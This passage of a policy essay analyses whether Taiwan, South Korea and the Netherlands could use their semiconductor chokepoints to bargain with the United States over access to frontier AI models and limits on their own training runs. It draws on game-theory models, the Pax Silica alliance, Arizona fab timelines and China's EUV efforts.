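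Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. Adapting a model the size of the one TAIDE released in 2024, which had eight billion parameters, with 100 billion fragments would therefore take about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than half the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. A serious national model might use 30 billion parameters for each fragment and train on 10 trillion fragments, which would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the level at which the draft would ban training. South Korea would have to abandon projects of that size, while Taiwan could continue work like TAIDE's.

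All three would also lose the right to host other countries' large training runs. For Taiwan and the Netherlands, this may be a bigger loss than giving up their own projects, since a foreign company can bring money and expertise that those projects lack.

An ally would find it harder to justify charging for continued supply. The allies already sell their chips and machines at a profit, and Washington will not want to pay twice for the same goods. It might pay for something extra, such as priority during a shortage or a guarantee against interruption. Otherwise the ally is asking for money not to cause harm, and Washington's response will depend on whether it believes the ally would really cut off supply.

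The type of agreement affects the value of a secure chip supply and the value of an ally's restraint in opposite ways. Under a bargain like the NPT, the United States would keep training models and buying accelerators, so a secure supply would be very valuable to it. South Korean restraint would be worth less, because American models would stay ahead anyway. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would stop frontier training too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would then catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so restraint by a country like South Korea would become essential. But American companies would need fewer new accelerators, and the allies might ask for compensation for lost sales.

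In the agreement, an ally should keep its guarantee of chip supply separate from its promise to forgo large training runs. If Washington broke its own promises, the ally could then suspend the guarantee without also restarting those runs and ending the whole agreement. The separation matters more over time, because Washington will be more tempted to break its promises once it can buy chips elsewhere.

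### A worked bargain

The mathematician John Nash's simple 1950 bargaining model shows how a chokepoint and retaliation could affect the division of gains. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, the ally's fallback is worth 10 and Washington's is worth 80. These numbers are invented and measure how much each side values an outcome.

Nash's solution is the division that gives the largest result when each side's gain over its fallback is multiplied together. If the ally gets 15 and Washington 85, each gains 5, and the product is 25. If the ally gets 12, the gains are 2 and 8, and the product is only 16. When the two sides can divide the total freely, the answer is always to give each side its fallback and split what remains equally:

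ally's share = ally's fallback + ½ × (total − ally's fallback − Washington's fallback)

The table applies the formula to three situations.

| Situation | Ally's fallback | Washington's fallback | Left to split | Ally gets | Washington gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chokepoint | 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Chokepoint, no retaliation | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Chokepoint and retaliation | −20 | 50 | 70 | 15 | 85 |

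The chokepoint lowers Washington's fallback from 80 to 50, which doubles the ally's share. Retaliation then lowers the ally's own fallback by the same 30 points and cancels the whole gain. But retaliation usually hurts Washington too. If Washington lost another 10 points by punishing the ally, its fallback would be 40 and the ally would get 20. The ally is therefore better off when Washington cannot punish it without much harm to itself, as Japan found in the dispute over Tokai.

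A fallback is what would happen without a deal, whatever either side says in advance. Suppose Taiwan announces an embargo but Washington is sure that TSMC would keep shipping. Washington's fallback is still 80, and Taiwan still gets 15. If Washington instead thinks an embargo has a one-in-five chance and does not plan to retaliate, its expected fallback is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74, and Taiwan gets 18.

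Retaliation also makes the embargo less believable. If talks failed, the ally would have to choose between −20 with an embargo and 10 without one. It would keep supplying, and Washington can work this out beforehand. But Taipei might also reasonably doubt Washington's threat to ban American parts from TSMC, because the ban would stop the plants that American companies rely on.

The equal split is an assumption. A patient or experienced negotiator may get more than half, and Washington can probably wait longer than Taipei. If the ally got only a quarter of what remained to split, its share in the second row would fall from 30 to 20.

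### Would linking chips to demands invite retaliation?

Brookings thinks that allies should not use their position in the supply chain to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects the United States to react even to a cautious joint effort by the middle powers to build their own AI capacity. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced accelerators, tighten the rules in cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part, or impose tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment.

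Forethought takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that middle powers will be "supplicants" unless they have a believable alternative, and that China is the only one. It says they should be willing to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington denies them adequate access to AI, but concedes that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

Selling more to China would also be a weak threat for the three chipmaking allies. Taiwan cannot arm a country that claims it, South Korea relies on American troops, and American law already forbids the most valuable sales. Dutch ministers have defended ASML's existing business in China but have not proposed expanding it to punish Washington.

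The Brookings warning is persuasive about open threats, but allies need not avoid mentioning chips altogether. Brookings recommends reciprocal commitments and says that mutual dependence is a reason for both sides to show restraint. Lim advised Seoul to use its chip industry to become a trusted partner, which also links chips to access but without threatening anyone.

In the bargaining model, an offer may work better than a threat. Suppose the ally's promise of priority deliveries and help with verification raises the value of the deal from 100 to 120. With the original fallbacks of 10 and 80, that leaves 30 to split evenly. The ally gets 25 and Washington 95, so both do better than they would under a threat that led to retaliation. Seoul could, for example, offer American companies the first right to buy additional memory and ask in return that Korean users never lose access to a model while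 Americans still have it.

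## Would the chipmaking allies gain by bargaining together?

An ally acting alone risks more retaliation than it can withstand if it threatens to withhold chips, and even the Netherlands, which has ASML, has gained little more than delays. Several writers have therefore suggested that allies combine their chokepoints.

### Proposals for a coalition

Guy Ward-Jackson, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants "middle powers" to pool their strengths in the AI supply chain and use them to negotiate for access to American frontier models. He wrote in response to the American controls on Fable 5. He accepts that ASML has given the Dutch almost no leverage, but argues that a group would withstand American retaliation better than a single country.

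Ward-Jackson takes his list of assets from an Economist article by the technology investor Judith Dada. It consists of Dutch lithography machines, South Korean high-bandwidth memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. His summary of the list omits Taiwan, whose exports American companies would miss sooner than almost anything on it. The United States also has plenty of energy, data and talent, so Canada, Norway, Germany and Britain would add little to a threat. They could still help by sharing the burden of retaliation.

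Ward-Jackson calls the coalition a cheap experiment, since its members would learn whether they could stick together before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their own frontier developer. But a failed threat could still bring tariffs, and it would encourage American companies to find other suppliers, as Japan's 2019 export restrictions encouraged South Korea to do. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also favours small coalitions, but wants them to form around products that several countries make together. One example is the light-based components in advanced AI chips, which depend on French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. Including an American company would give someone in the United States a reason to defend the arrangement.

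A more drastic plan from 2025 would have middle powers use trade to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept inspections and training limits like those in the MIRI draft. They would impose increasingly severe measures on countries outside the agreement:

1. From the start, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
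2. If a country's AI research crossed agreed limits, they would tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
3. If the research became more dangerous, they would move to a broad embargo and then to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

All members would act at the same time, so the target could not retaliate against just one of them. One drafter has since suggested very heavy penalties for any member that defects.

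The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands together have less than 4 per cent of the output and about 1 per cent of the population. Adding the rest of the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada would bring their share of the population to only about 9 per cent, so the agreement would probably need India or several other very populous countries.

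The legal argument for using force is weak. The UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one. The drafters also concede that a superpower might put up with enormous losses if it thought superintelligence was close. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip plants and cloud access could enforce a halt without every country joining. But American companies design most of the chips and own much of the cloud, so a halt would be far easier to enforce with the United States in the coalition.

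Members of such a coalition would give up frontier AI without compensation from Washington, hoping to make everyone else give it up too.

### Would Washington pick off the members?

Ward-Jackson was replying to Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that building a competitive frontier developer outside the United States would cost about $500 billion over four years, including the cost of about three million accelerators. That averages $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects the five biggest American spenders on data centres to invest in 2026. No middle power could pay for the project alone, so Leicht considers whether a coalition would survive American pressure.

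He expects Washington to approach the members one at a time. It might offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. South Korea and Japan also seem unlikely to be reliable members, because they need American security guarantees. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that including Taiwan would be "really stretching the limits" of realism. He also warned that Washington could retaliate in unrelated areas, for example by raising tariffs or withholding intelligence that Europe needs for Ukraine.

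If Leicht is right, a coalition based on chips has a serious problem, because the allies that could hurt American AI companies within weeks are the least likely to join. The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. They would have ASML's machines but not TSMC's plants or South Korean memory, and they would need a year or more to do much damage.

Leicht would discourage members from leaving by requiring a nonrefundable upfront payment. This works for a jointly funded company, but it is harder to do in a coalition that withholds chips, because any member can resume exports at any time.

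Leicht thinks chokepoints are normally "only of limited use", but he would use them as a "coercion shield" for the project. If Washington blocked accelerator sales to the project, its members would hold back EUV machines, and memory too if South Korea had joined. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. Washington might give way because the demand is modest and because many Americans would expect the project to fail. Washington would have more reason to resist a demand for guaranteed model access or a share of its computing power.

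The project could also let the coalition demand more in return for forgoing frontier AI. If the coalition were already building a competitive model, it would have leverage from its AI capability as well as from its chip supply, so Washington would have more reason to make concessions to get it to stop. But Leicht doesn't expect governments to fund the project.

### Would one bloc get a larger share?

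Even a coalition that stayed together might get less than its members could get separately. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, helps to explain why. It divides the gains from cooperation according to what each participant adds. A participant's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time.

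Suppose the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can produce gains worth 100 together, but nothing if any of them is missing. If they join one at a time, only the last adds anything, and it adds the full 100. Each country comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so its share, the average of what it adds, is 6/24 of 100, or 25. The three suppliers get 75 between them.

If the suppliers merge into a single bargainer, there are two participants, and each comes last in half of the orders. The suppliers therefore get 50 between them. That is 25 less than they would get separately, because they have one veto over the whole deal instead of three.

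In 1988, the economists Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky published a similar result about whether two groups of workers should unionize together or separately. A joint union does better if the employer can easily replace one group with the other, because it stops the employer from playing them off against each other. Separate unions do better if the two kinds of work are complementary, because each group can disrupt production by itself.

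The chipmaking allies are mostly complementary, since an accelerator needs both a Taiwanese processor and, usually, South Korean memory. The table compares three cases.

| Case | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | Suppliers' total, separate | Suppliers' total, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers indispensable | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Any one supplier is enough | 75 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 50 |
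| Unequal suppliers | 35 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 65 | 50 |

If the United States needs only one supplier, and any one will do, a supplier adds value only when it joins second, right after the United States. That happens in two of the 24 possible joining orders, so each supplier's share is about 8 percent.

The last row uses invented figures that are closer to the real positions. Taiwan is still indispensable. Without South Korean memory, 20 per cent of the gains survive because Micron can supply some. Without new Dutch machines, 80 per cent survive because chipmakers can keep using the ones they have. With neither, 16 per cent survive (20 per cent of 80 per cent).

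In this case the suppliers would also quarrel over how to share their 50. An equal split would give each almost 17, which is three times what the Netherlands would get alone but half what Taiwan would get alone, so Taiwan would want something else in return for joining.

### What pooling could add

The Shapley calculation assumes that each supplier could withhold its goods, but the risk of retaliation makes this doubtful. It also assumes that the parties always reach a deal. In practice, three governments with separate vetoes might each demand so much that the talks fail.

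Let p be the chance that Washington believes the three suppliers' separate threats, and q the chance that it believes a threat from the merged bloc. If a threat gains nothing unless Washington believes it, the suppliers can expect 75p separately and 50q together. They gain by merging only if q is more than one and a half times p. If p is 20 per cent, for example, they can expect 15 separately, so the bloc needs more than a 30 per cent chance of being believed.

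A coalition could make its threats more believable by sharing the cost of American retaliation. If American tariffs cost South Korea $9 billion and three members split the loss equally, South Korea would lose $3 billion. Washington could respond by putting tariffs on all three. Cutting off American parts to all three would be harder, since stopping TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML together would also stop most of the supply that American AI companies rely on.

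Members could not share a loss of military protection in the same way. If the United States withdrew troops from South Korea, a payment from the Dutch government would not replace them. Taiwan and South Korea would therefore still risk losing American protection, the punishment they fear most.

Pooling could also make it harder for the United States to replace lost imports. If Taiwan or South Korea stopped exports, American companies would try to build more plants at home, and those plants would need ASML's machines. A Dutch ban on deliveries would do little immediate damage alone, but it could make the damage from another ally's embargo last much longer. Japan could do something similar by withholding photoresist.

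If one member made a separate deal, it would damage this coalition less than it would damage an oil cartel. When one oil producer breaks an embargo, buyers get some oil. If South Korea resumed memory exports while Taiwan held out, American companies would have memory but too few processors to use it with. But Taiwan would then face retaliation with less help and might give in as well.

To discourage separate deals, the allies could agree that any concession one of them wins on AI must go to all of them. South Korea already has a weaker promise from Washington about chip tariffs. Under such a rule, Washington would have to give up much more to grant Seoul a special exemption, though it might then refuse to exempt anyone.

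The allies might do best to keep their demands and vetoes separate but promise to support any member that Washington punishes. South Korea could still ask for firmer commitments on troops, for example, and the Netherlands for freedom to sell machines. The allies would avoid what they would lose by merging their demands and vetoes, and would still have some protection against retaliation. But each government would have to persuade its voters to accept harm from another country's dispute with the United States.

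### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a coalition of chipmaking countries, but the United States founded and leads it. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make supply chains for chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals less dependent on China. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* lists seven founding signatories. The table adds the later members named in RTTNews' *Norway Joins US-led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

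| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| By May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands |
| Due to sign in the same week of June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |

That makes 23, one fewer than Brookings counts, and the published lists differ slightly. For example, the Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) already included Greece in February.

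Taiwan took part in the founding summit as a guest but has not signed, although it makes more of the hardware than any signatory. Its lack of diplomatic recognition may be part of the reason. An article for the Washington think tank CEPA suggests that the group favours countries whose foreign policy aligns with that of the US over those with the most important technology.

Members of Pax Silica promise very little. They sign a non-binding declaration, which commits the Netherlands to no payments or legal restrictions, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals, enough to buy roughly one EUV machine.

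Joining was correspondingly easy. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors authorised the EU's signature in early June without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment.

In November, ten of the signatories went slightly further with the San Francisco Declaration. South Korea and Japan signed it, but the Netherlands and the EU did not. The text, as given in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), treats protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure as a shared task and proposes five working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and AI security. It does not guarantee its members chips, model access or help against retaliation.

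### Does it organise the allies or direct them?

The Dutch government hoped that joining Pax Silica would help the country keep its leading role in chipmaking (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma also suggested that membership could bring AI funding and high-tech jobs, and ASML supported the decision (Computable, *Nederland sluit zich aan bij Pax Silica*, 2026). But Sjoerdsma signed the same week he was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026).

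Joining did not settle that dispute. Five months later, the Dutch government gave one of its strongest warnings yet about the bill, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). This only partly tests the value of membership, since the State Department runs Pax Silica and the bill came from Congress, but it shows that the Dutch did not obtain protection from the bill before signing.

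*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, presents the group as a way for Washington to decide who belongs to the supply chain and on what terms. Members would get priority in a disruption, while other countries could still buy chips under American rules. The paper also argues that Washington prefers to deal with European countries one by one because a divided Europe is easier to manage. That argument is weaker now that the EU has joined, but individual European governments have joined too and can still bargain separately.

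Washington also asks its partners for discipline over China while making exceptions for itself, as Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist quoted by CEPA, points out. It allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips in China in return for a 25 per cent fee.

The San Francisco Declaration mentions "coordinated efforts to address economic coercion", which could help an ally under American pressure, but it was aimed mainly at hostile outsiders and sets out no procedure for a dispute with Washington. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" also suggests that American officials might oppose a separate allied group.

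Pax Silica therefore does more to coordinate the allies behind American policy than to help them bargain over it. The working groups could still help officials from Seoul and Tokyo learn where their interests overlap, but those officials would need to meet without the Americans to plan a joint response to American pressure.

### Where the allies' interests conflict

The chipmaking allies disagree most about China. Koh (2026), an economist at the regional research organisation AMRO, finds that about 60 per cent of South Korea's semiconductor exports over the past decade went to China and Hong Kong. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* puts South Korea's chip exports in 2025 at $173.4 billion. At the ten-year average share, about $104 billion of those exports would have gone to China and Hong Kong, though many of the chips end up in products that Chinese factories export. China provides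 about a fifth of ASML's revenue and less than a tenth of TSMC's.

South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore like to keep selling to China, while Taiwan is tightening its own controls. A coalition that included Taiwan could hardly threaten to sell China more advanced equipment. It could not easily offer Washington tighter controls either, because South Korea and the Netherlands would bear most of the cost.

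Their security needs also differ. The Netherlands could quarrel with Washington over trade and still expect its European neighbours to help defend it, so it might accept a long dispute that South Korea and Taiwan could not risk.

The allies' companies also compete with each other. If Taiwan stopped exporting processors, Samsung's foundry would be one of the first places American customers turned to. CEPA's *Korea Rivals Taiwan in Chip Prowess* describes South Korea as becoming as indispensable as Taiwan. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India develop an alternative to ASML's machines, with Japanese materials, South Korean factories and Emirati money. A second supplier would benefit South Korea but end the Dutch monopoly.

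A narrower agreement on sales to China might be more realistic. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* argues that the United States cannot substantially slow China's progress without the help of allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. Those allies could agree on which controls they would accept, and they would not have to withhold anything from American companies.

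Japan and the Netherlands have the clearest reason to bargain together, because the MATCH Act would set both a deadline. According to HK01, the Dutch want to keep selling less advanced machines to China partly because Japanese companies might otherwise replace them. A common position would reassure each country that the other would not take its customers. The main nuclear suppliers addressed a similar worry in the 1970s by agreeing on common export guidelines. EU governments have already backed the Dutch over the bill. However, a Dutch-Japanese agreement would do little for Taiwan or South Korea if Washington asked them to forgo frontier AI.

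## How long will the leverage last, and can a bargain outlive it?

Belgium's hold over uranium lasted about a decade, and the American monopoly on enrichment faded once Europe had its own plants. The chipmaking allies may also lose their leverage, because the United States is pressing companies to make more chips on American soil. An ally that forgoes frontier AI needs to know roughly how many years its leverage will last, and whether Washington would keep its promises after that.

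### Pledges and working factories

In 2020 TSMC promised to invest $12 billion in Arizona, and it has since raised that to $265 billion for twelve facilities, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. By December 2026 only one of its chip plants there was in mass production. Pollard and Brown's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* (2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts that plant's output at up to 24,000 wafers a month, about 2.3 per cent of the world's projected advanced output for the year. TSMC employs 3,500 people in Arizona, and the White House expects the new facilities to create 10,000 direct jobs, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump heads to Arizona to highlight jobs tied to AI boom*.

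The table shows the progress of each part of the site. It draws mainly on *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The estimates assume that the third plant will take about as long as the second to start production after receiving equipment, and that the fourth will take three or four years to build.

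| Facility in Arizona | Progress in 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First plant (4 nm) | Working | Under way |
| Second plant (3 nm) | Equipment due from the last quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third plant | Equipment due in September 2027 | About 2028 (estimate) |
| Fourth plant | Site preparation | About 2030 (estimate) |
| Fifth phase | Ground-breaking planned for 4 December | No firm date |
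| First packaging plant | Under construction | By 2029 |

These dates can move earlier or later. TSMC brought the second plant forward from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported. But its chairman, C.C. Wei, would not give a firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion plant in Texas, but has told the state that its decision depends on a property tax exemption, according to The News International's *Trump set to launch major TSMC expansion* (2026).

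Packaging will probably be the first chokepoint to weaken. The American company Amkor plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in early 2028, ahead of TSMC's plant there, according to UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用*. Wei seems happy to share this business. He told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity was so short that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival method because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

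Fabrication will take longer to replace. TSMC aims to have 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in America by the early 2030s. If it succeeds, and North American customers still account for 74 per cent of its sales, the American plants could meet about 40 per cent of those customers' needs (30 ÷ 74). If American companies' computing power would otherwise triple each year, a one-year halt in Taiwan would then leave them with about 60 per cent of what they would have had (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓), compared with a third without the American plants. Washington could raise the 60 per cent figure by making TSMC prioritise AI chips over phone chips in Arizona, but the loss would still be serious.

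South Korea's position depends on whether its rivals grow faster than the market. Micron earns about 18 per cent of HBM revenue. If it tripled its output while the market doubled, its share would rise to only 27 per cent, and if the market also tripled, Micron's share would not change. Several of the largest new memory plants will also be Korean.

### What keeps the allies strong

TSMC is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan, while in July it added four or more to its Arizona plans. America's share of capacity will therefore rise more slowly than the investment figures suggest. Five plants were due to begin increasing 2-nanometre production in 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

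The newest processes also start in Taiwan, because the engineers who develop them need to work closely with the plant. A14 is due in 2028, and two improved versions in 2029. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a process, build the capacity and reach high volumes. Samsung and Intel already have advanced processes, but he thinks a customer that switched to either would need about five years to design its chips and get them into mass production. He has an interest in keeping customers from leaving.

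Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then. He already discounts his customers' forecasts because they add up to more than he believes. "All the truth together is not a truth," he said. Pollard and Brown call an AI chip bust a distinct possibility. If one came, plants would stand idle and the allies would lose much of their leverage years before America could make its own chips.

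The Netherlands may gain leverage from the move to Arizona. Every advanced plant in America needs EUV machines and people to service them, so a Dutch ban on sales to the United States alone would hurt more in 2032 than today.

### China's EUV prototype

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The machine takes up nearly an entire factory floor. The team, which included former ASML engineers, used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, often bought at auction. The prototype could generate EUV light, but James reported in August 2026, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, that it had made no chips.

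The Chinese government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. According to Mint, most experts consider 2028 unrealistic and think a working machine could be a decade away, though they concede that China is moving faster than they expected.

China's mirrors are still several steps behind Zeiss's in precision, and its light sources also need to improve. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a source that it says produces more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that ASML's demonstration machines used sources of about 10 watts in 2007. ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

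At ASML's pace, getting from 15 watts to 250 would take about eleven years, until 2037. China could be faster because it knows the method works and employs people who have used it. But Langdao apparently measured its light at the plasma, before any of it was lost on the way to the wafer, so it may be further behind than the wattage suggests. It is also unclear how Langdao's source compares with the one in Shenzhen, whose details are secret. Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, has raised only about $7 million for its own source, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026).

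Making machines in quantity is a separate problem. China produces about five DUV machines a year, James reports, compared with ASML's 130. Until China has EUV, it can keep using DUV machines, but each extra exposure adds to the cost. Lithography expert Chris Mack told Tom's Hardware (*China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*) that one EUV exposure costs about as much as three DUV exposures and is cheaper than four or more.

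If China built its own EUV machines, American companies would almost certainly not buy them, so they would still depend on ASML. But Washington would no longer need to persuade The Hague to keep EUV from China, which would cost the Netherlands some export leverage. The three allies would also see less of the world's chip production, so their records would be less useful for verifying an agreement. But an embargo would alarm Washington more if China could keep expanding its computing power while the embargo lasted.

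The table gives rough estimates of how long each chokepoint will last, assuming that demand stays strong and nobody starts a war over Taiwan.

| Chokepoint | Dated plans | When it will probably be much weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese packaging | Amkor in early 2028, TSMC in Arizona by 2029 | About 2030 |
| Taiwanese fabrication | More Arizona plants from 2027 to the early 2030s | Mid-2030s |
| South Korean HBM | Most new memory plants from 2028 | Early to mid-2030s |
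| Dutch EUV machines | Only China's, with a target of 2028 | After 2035 for American buyers |

### Why Washington might stop keeping its promises

Suppose Washington promises an ally access to its best models for twenty years, and the ally promises not to train its own in that time. Suppose also that the ally's chokepoint lasts eight years, roughly the estimate for Taiwanese fabrication. From the ninth year on, the ally can't do much if Washington breaks its promise.

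The political scientist James Fearon described this kind of commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, even if the promise is sincere. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight early, although both states would be better off with a lasting settlement. Fearon adds that states may refuse even small concessions that would weaken them in later bargaining. Similarly, an ally that expects its chokepoint to fade may impose an embargo early or refuse to sign an agreement.

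In an example with invented numbers, the ally gains 10 a year from access to the models and loses 6 a year by forgoing frontier AI. Washington loses 4 a year in control and scarce computing power by giving access, but it gains more than that from the ally's restraint. For the first eight years, the ally could respond to a broken promise by withholding supplies, and Washington would lose 10 a year, so Washington keeps its promise. From the ninth year, without that threat, Washington can avoid losing 4 a year by ending access.

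| | Washington keeps its promise for 20 years | Washington stops after 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of access to the ally | 200 | 80 |
| Cost to the ally of abstaining for 20 years | 120 | 120 |
| Ally's net result | +80 | −40 |

An ally that expects the second outcome will refuse, and both sides will lose a deal that could have helped them. Washington might still keep its word to protect its reputation with other allies, if that reputation were worth more than 4 a year. But Carter's troop withdrawal plan and the model controls of June 2026 suggest that an ally should not count on this. Washington could also break the promise gradually, releasing new models to the ally six months late, then a year late.

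### Ways to make the bargain last

**Early payment.** In the example, an extra 40 would cover the ally's expected loss. Washington could pay 5 a year during the eight years when the ally can still respond to a missed payment. South Korea kept the weapons it received in the 1970s even when Carter went back on Ford's promise about troops. But an ally that has collected everything has less reason to keep its own promise, so Washington would want to hold some back.

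Washington cannot easily repossess accelerators in a Korean data centre, but their share of total computing power would soon shrink. If American computing power triples every year, a fixed stock equal to 5 per cent of it today will equal about 0.06 per cent after four years (5 ÷ 3⁴). The ally would need new deliveries every year to keep its share, and Washington could stop them. Hardware therefore protects the ally better against a sudden cut-off than against a slow one.

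An ally that owned shares in American AI companies would keep earning money from them after it lost its chokepoint in chipmaking, and would earn the most if those companies prospered. The shares would not give it access to a model, though, and the American government could tax or freeze them. Freezing them would frighten other foreign investors, which gives the ally some protection against it. The companies might also fail, or a competitor might take most of the profits.

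**Staged abstention.** The ally could promise to abstain for two years at a time and renew only if Washington had kept its side. If Washington ended access just after the fourth renewal, the ally would lose 12 from two more years of abstention, instead of 72 from the remaining twelve. It would still keep 20 of the 32 it had gained in the first eight years. But Washington would get much less certainty and would offer less in return. An ally that depended on American troops might also find it hard to refuse a renewal.

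**A right to resume development** makes staged abstention worth something only if the ally could catch up. If the largest training runs grew threefold a year, they would be about 6,600 times larger after eight years (3⁸). The ally would not be that far behind in capability, because it could start from open-weight models and published research, and newer chips would make the same training cheaper. But it would have few engineers who had trained a frontier model, and it might need Washington's permission to get enough accelerators.

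The value of an ally's right to resume depends largely on who else has stopped. If the United States and China had also stopped, the frontier would stay where it was, and the ally might reach it in the couple of years that Scher and colleagues estimate. The right would then be valuable, but exercising it could bring down the whole agreement. If only the allies had stopped, the right would lose value every year as the frontier advanced.

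An ally can slow this decline by keeping its engineers working on models below the limit and its accelerators under inspection, so that it could quickly resume work above the limit. Japan kept a similar option when it won permission to run its Tokai reprocessing plant. The ally's ability to restart would make Washington worry about how quickly it could break its promise, and Washington might demand stricter inspections in return.

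### The cost of using leverage and the cost of waiting

An ally that threatens to withhold supplies gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. Suppose its chokepoint would bring it benefits worth 10 units a year for eight years. If a threat wins a single concession worth 25 units but leads American companies to replace the ally three years sooner, the ally loses 30 units of benefits and ends up 5 units worse off.

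How much leverage an ally loses by making a threat depends on how easily its customers can speed up the search for a substitute. They could order more packaging lines fairly quickly, but money alone would not produce a rival to ASML. A Dutch threat would therefore speed up substitution less than a Taiwanese or South Korean one, although Washington could retaliate against ASML just as quickly.

Keeping quiet does not preserve the leverage either. TSMC accelerated its second Arizona plant although Taiwan had made no threats, and American trade officials proposed tariffs on South Korea partly because its memory industry might become a chokepoint. In the earlier bargaining example, a chokepoint raised the ally's share from 15 to 30 if Washington did not retaliate. If new factories steadily removed that advantage over eight years, the share the ally could obtain would fall by almost 2 for each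 year it waited.

South Korea has another reason to bargain soon. If its models fall further behind the American ones, its promise not to train models of its own will be worth less to Washington.

The allies' leverage may not decline at once, because demand could outgrow supply for a few more years. Taiwan and South Korea will probably have the most leverage in 2027 and 2028, before American packaging plants and most of the new memory plants open. The Netherlands can wait longer, and might even gain leverage once Arizona has more of ASML's machines. If the three tried to bargain together, they would therefore have trouble agreeing on when to start.
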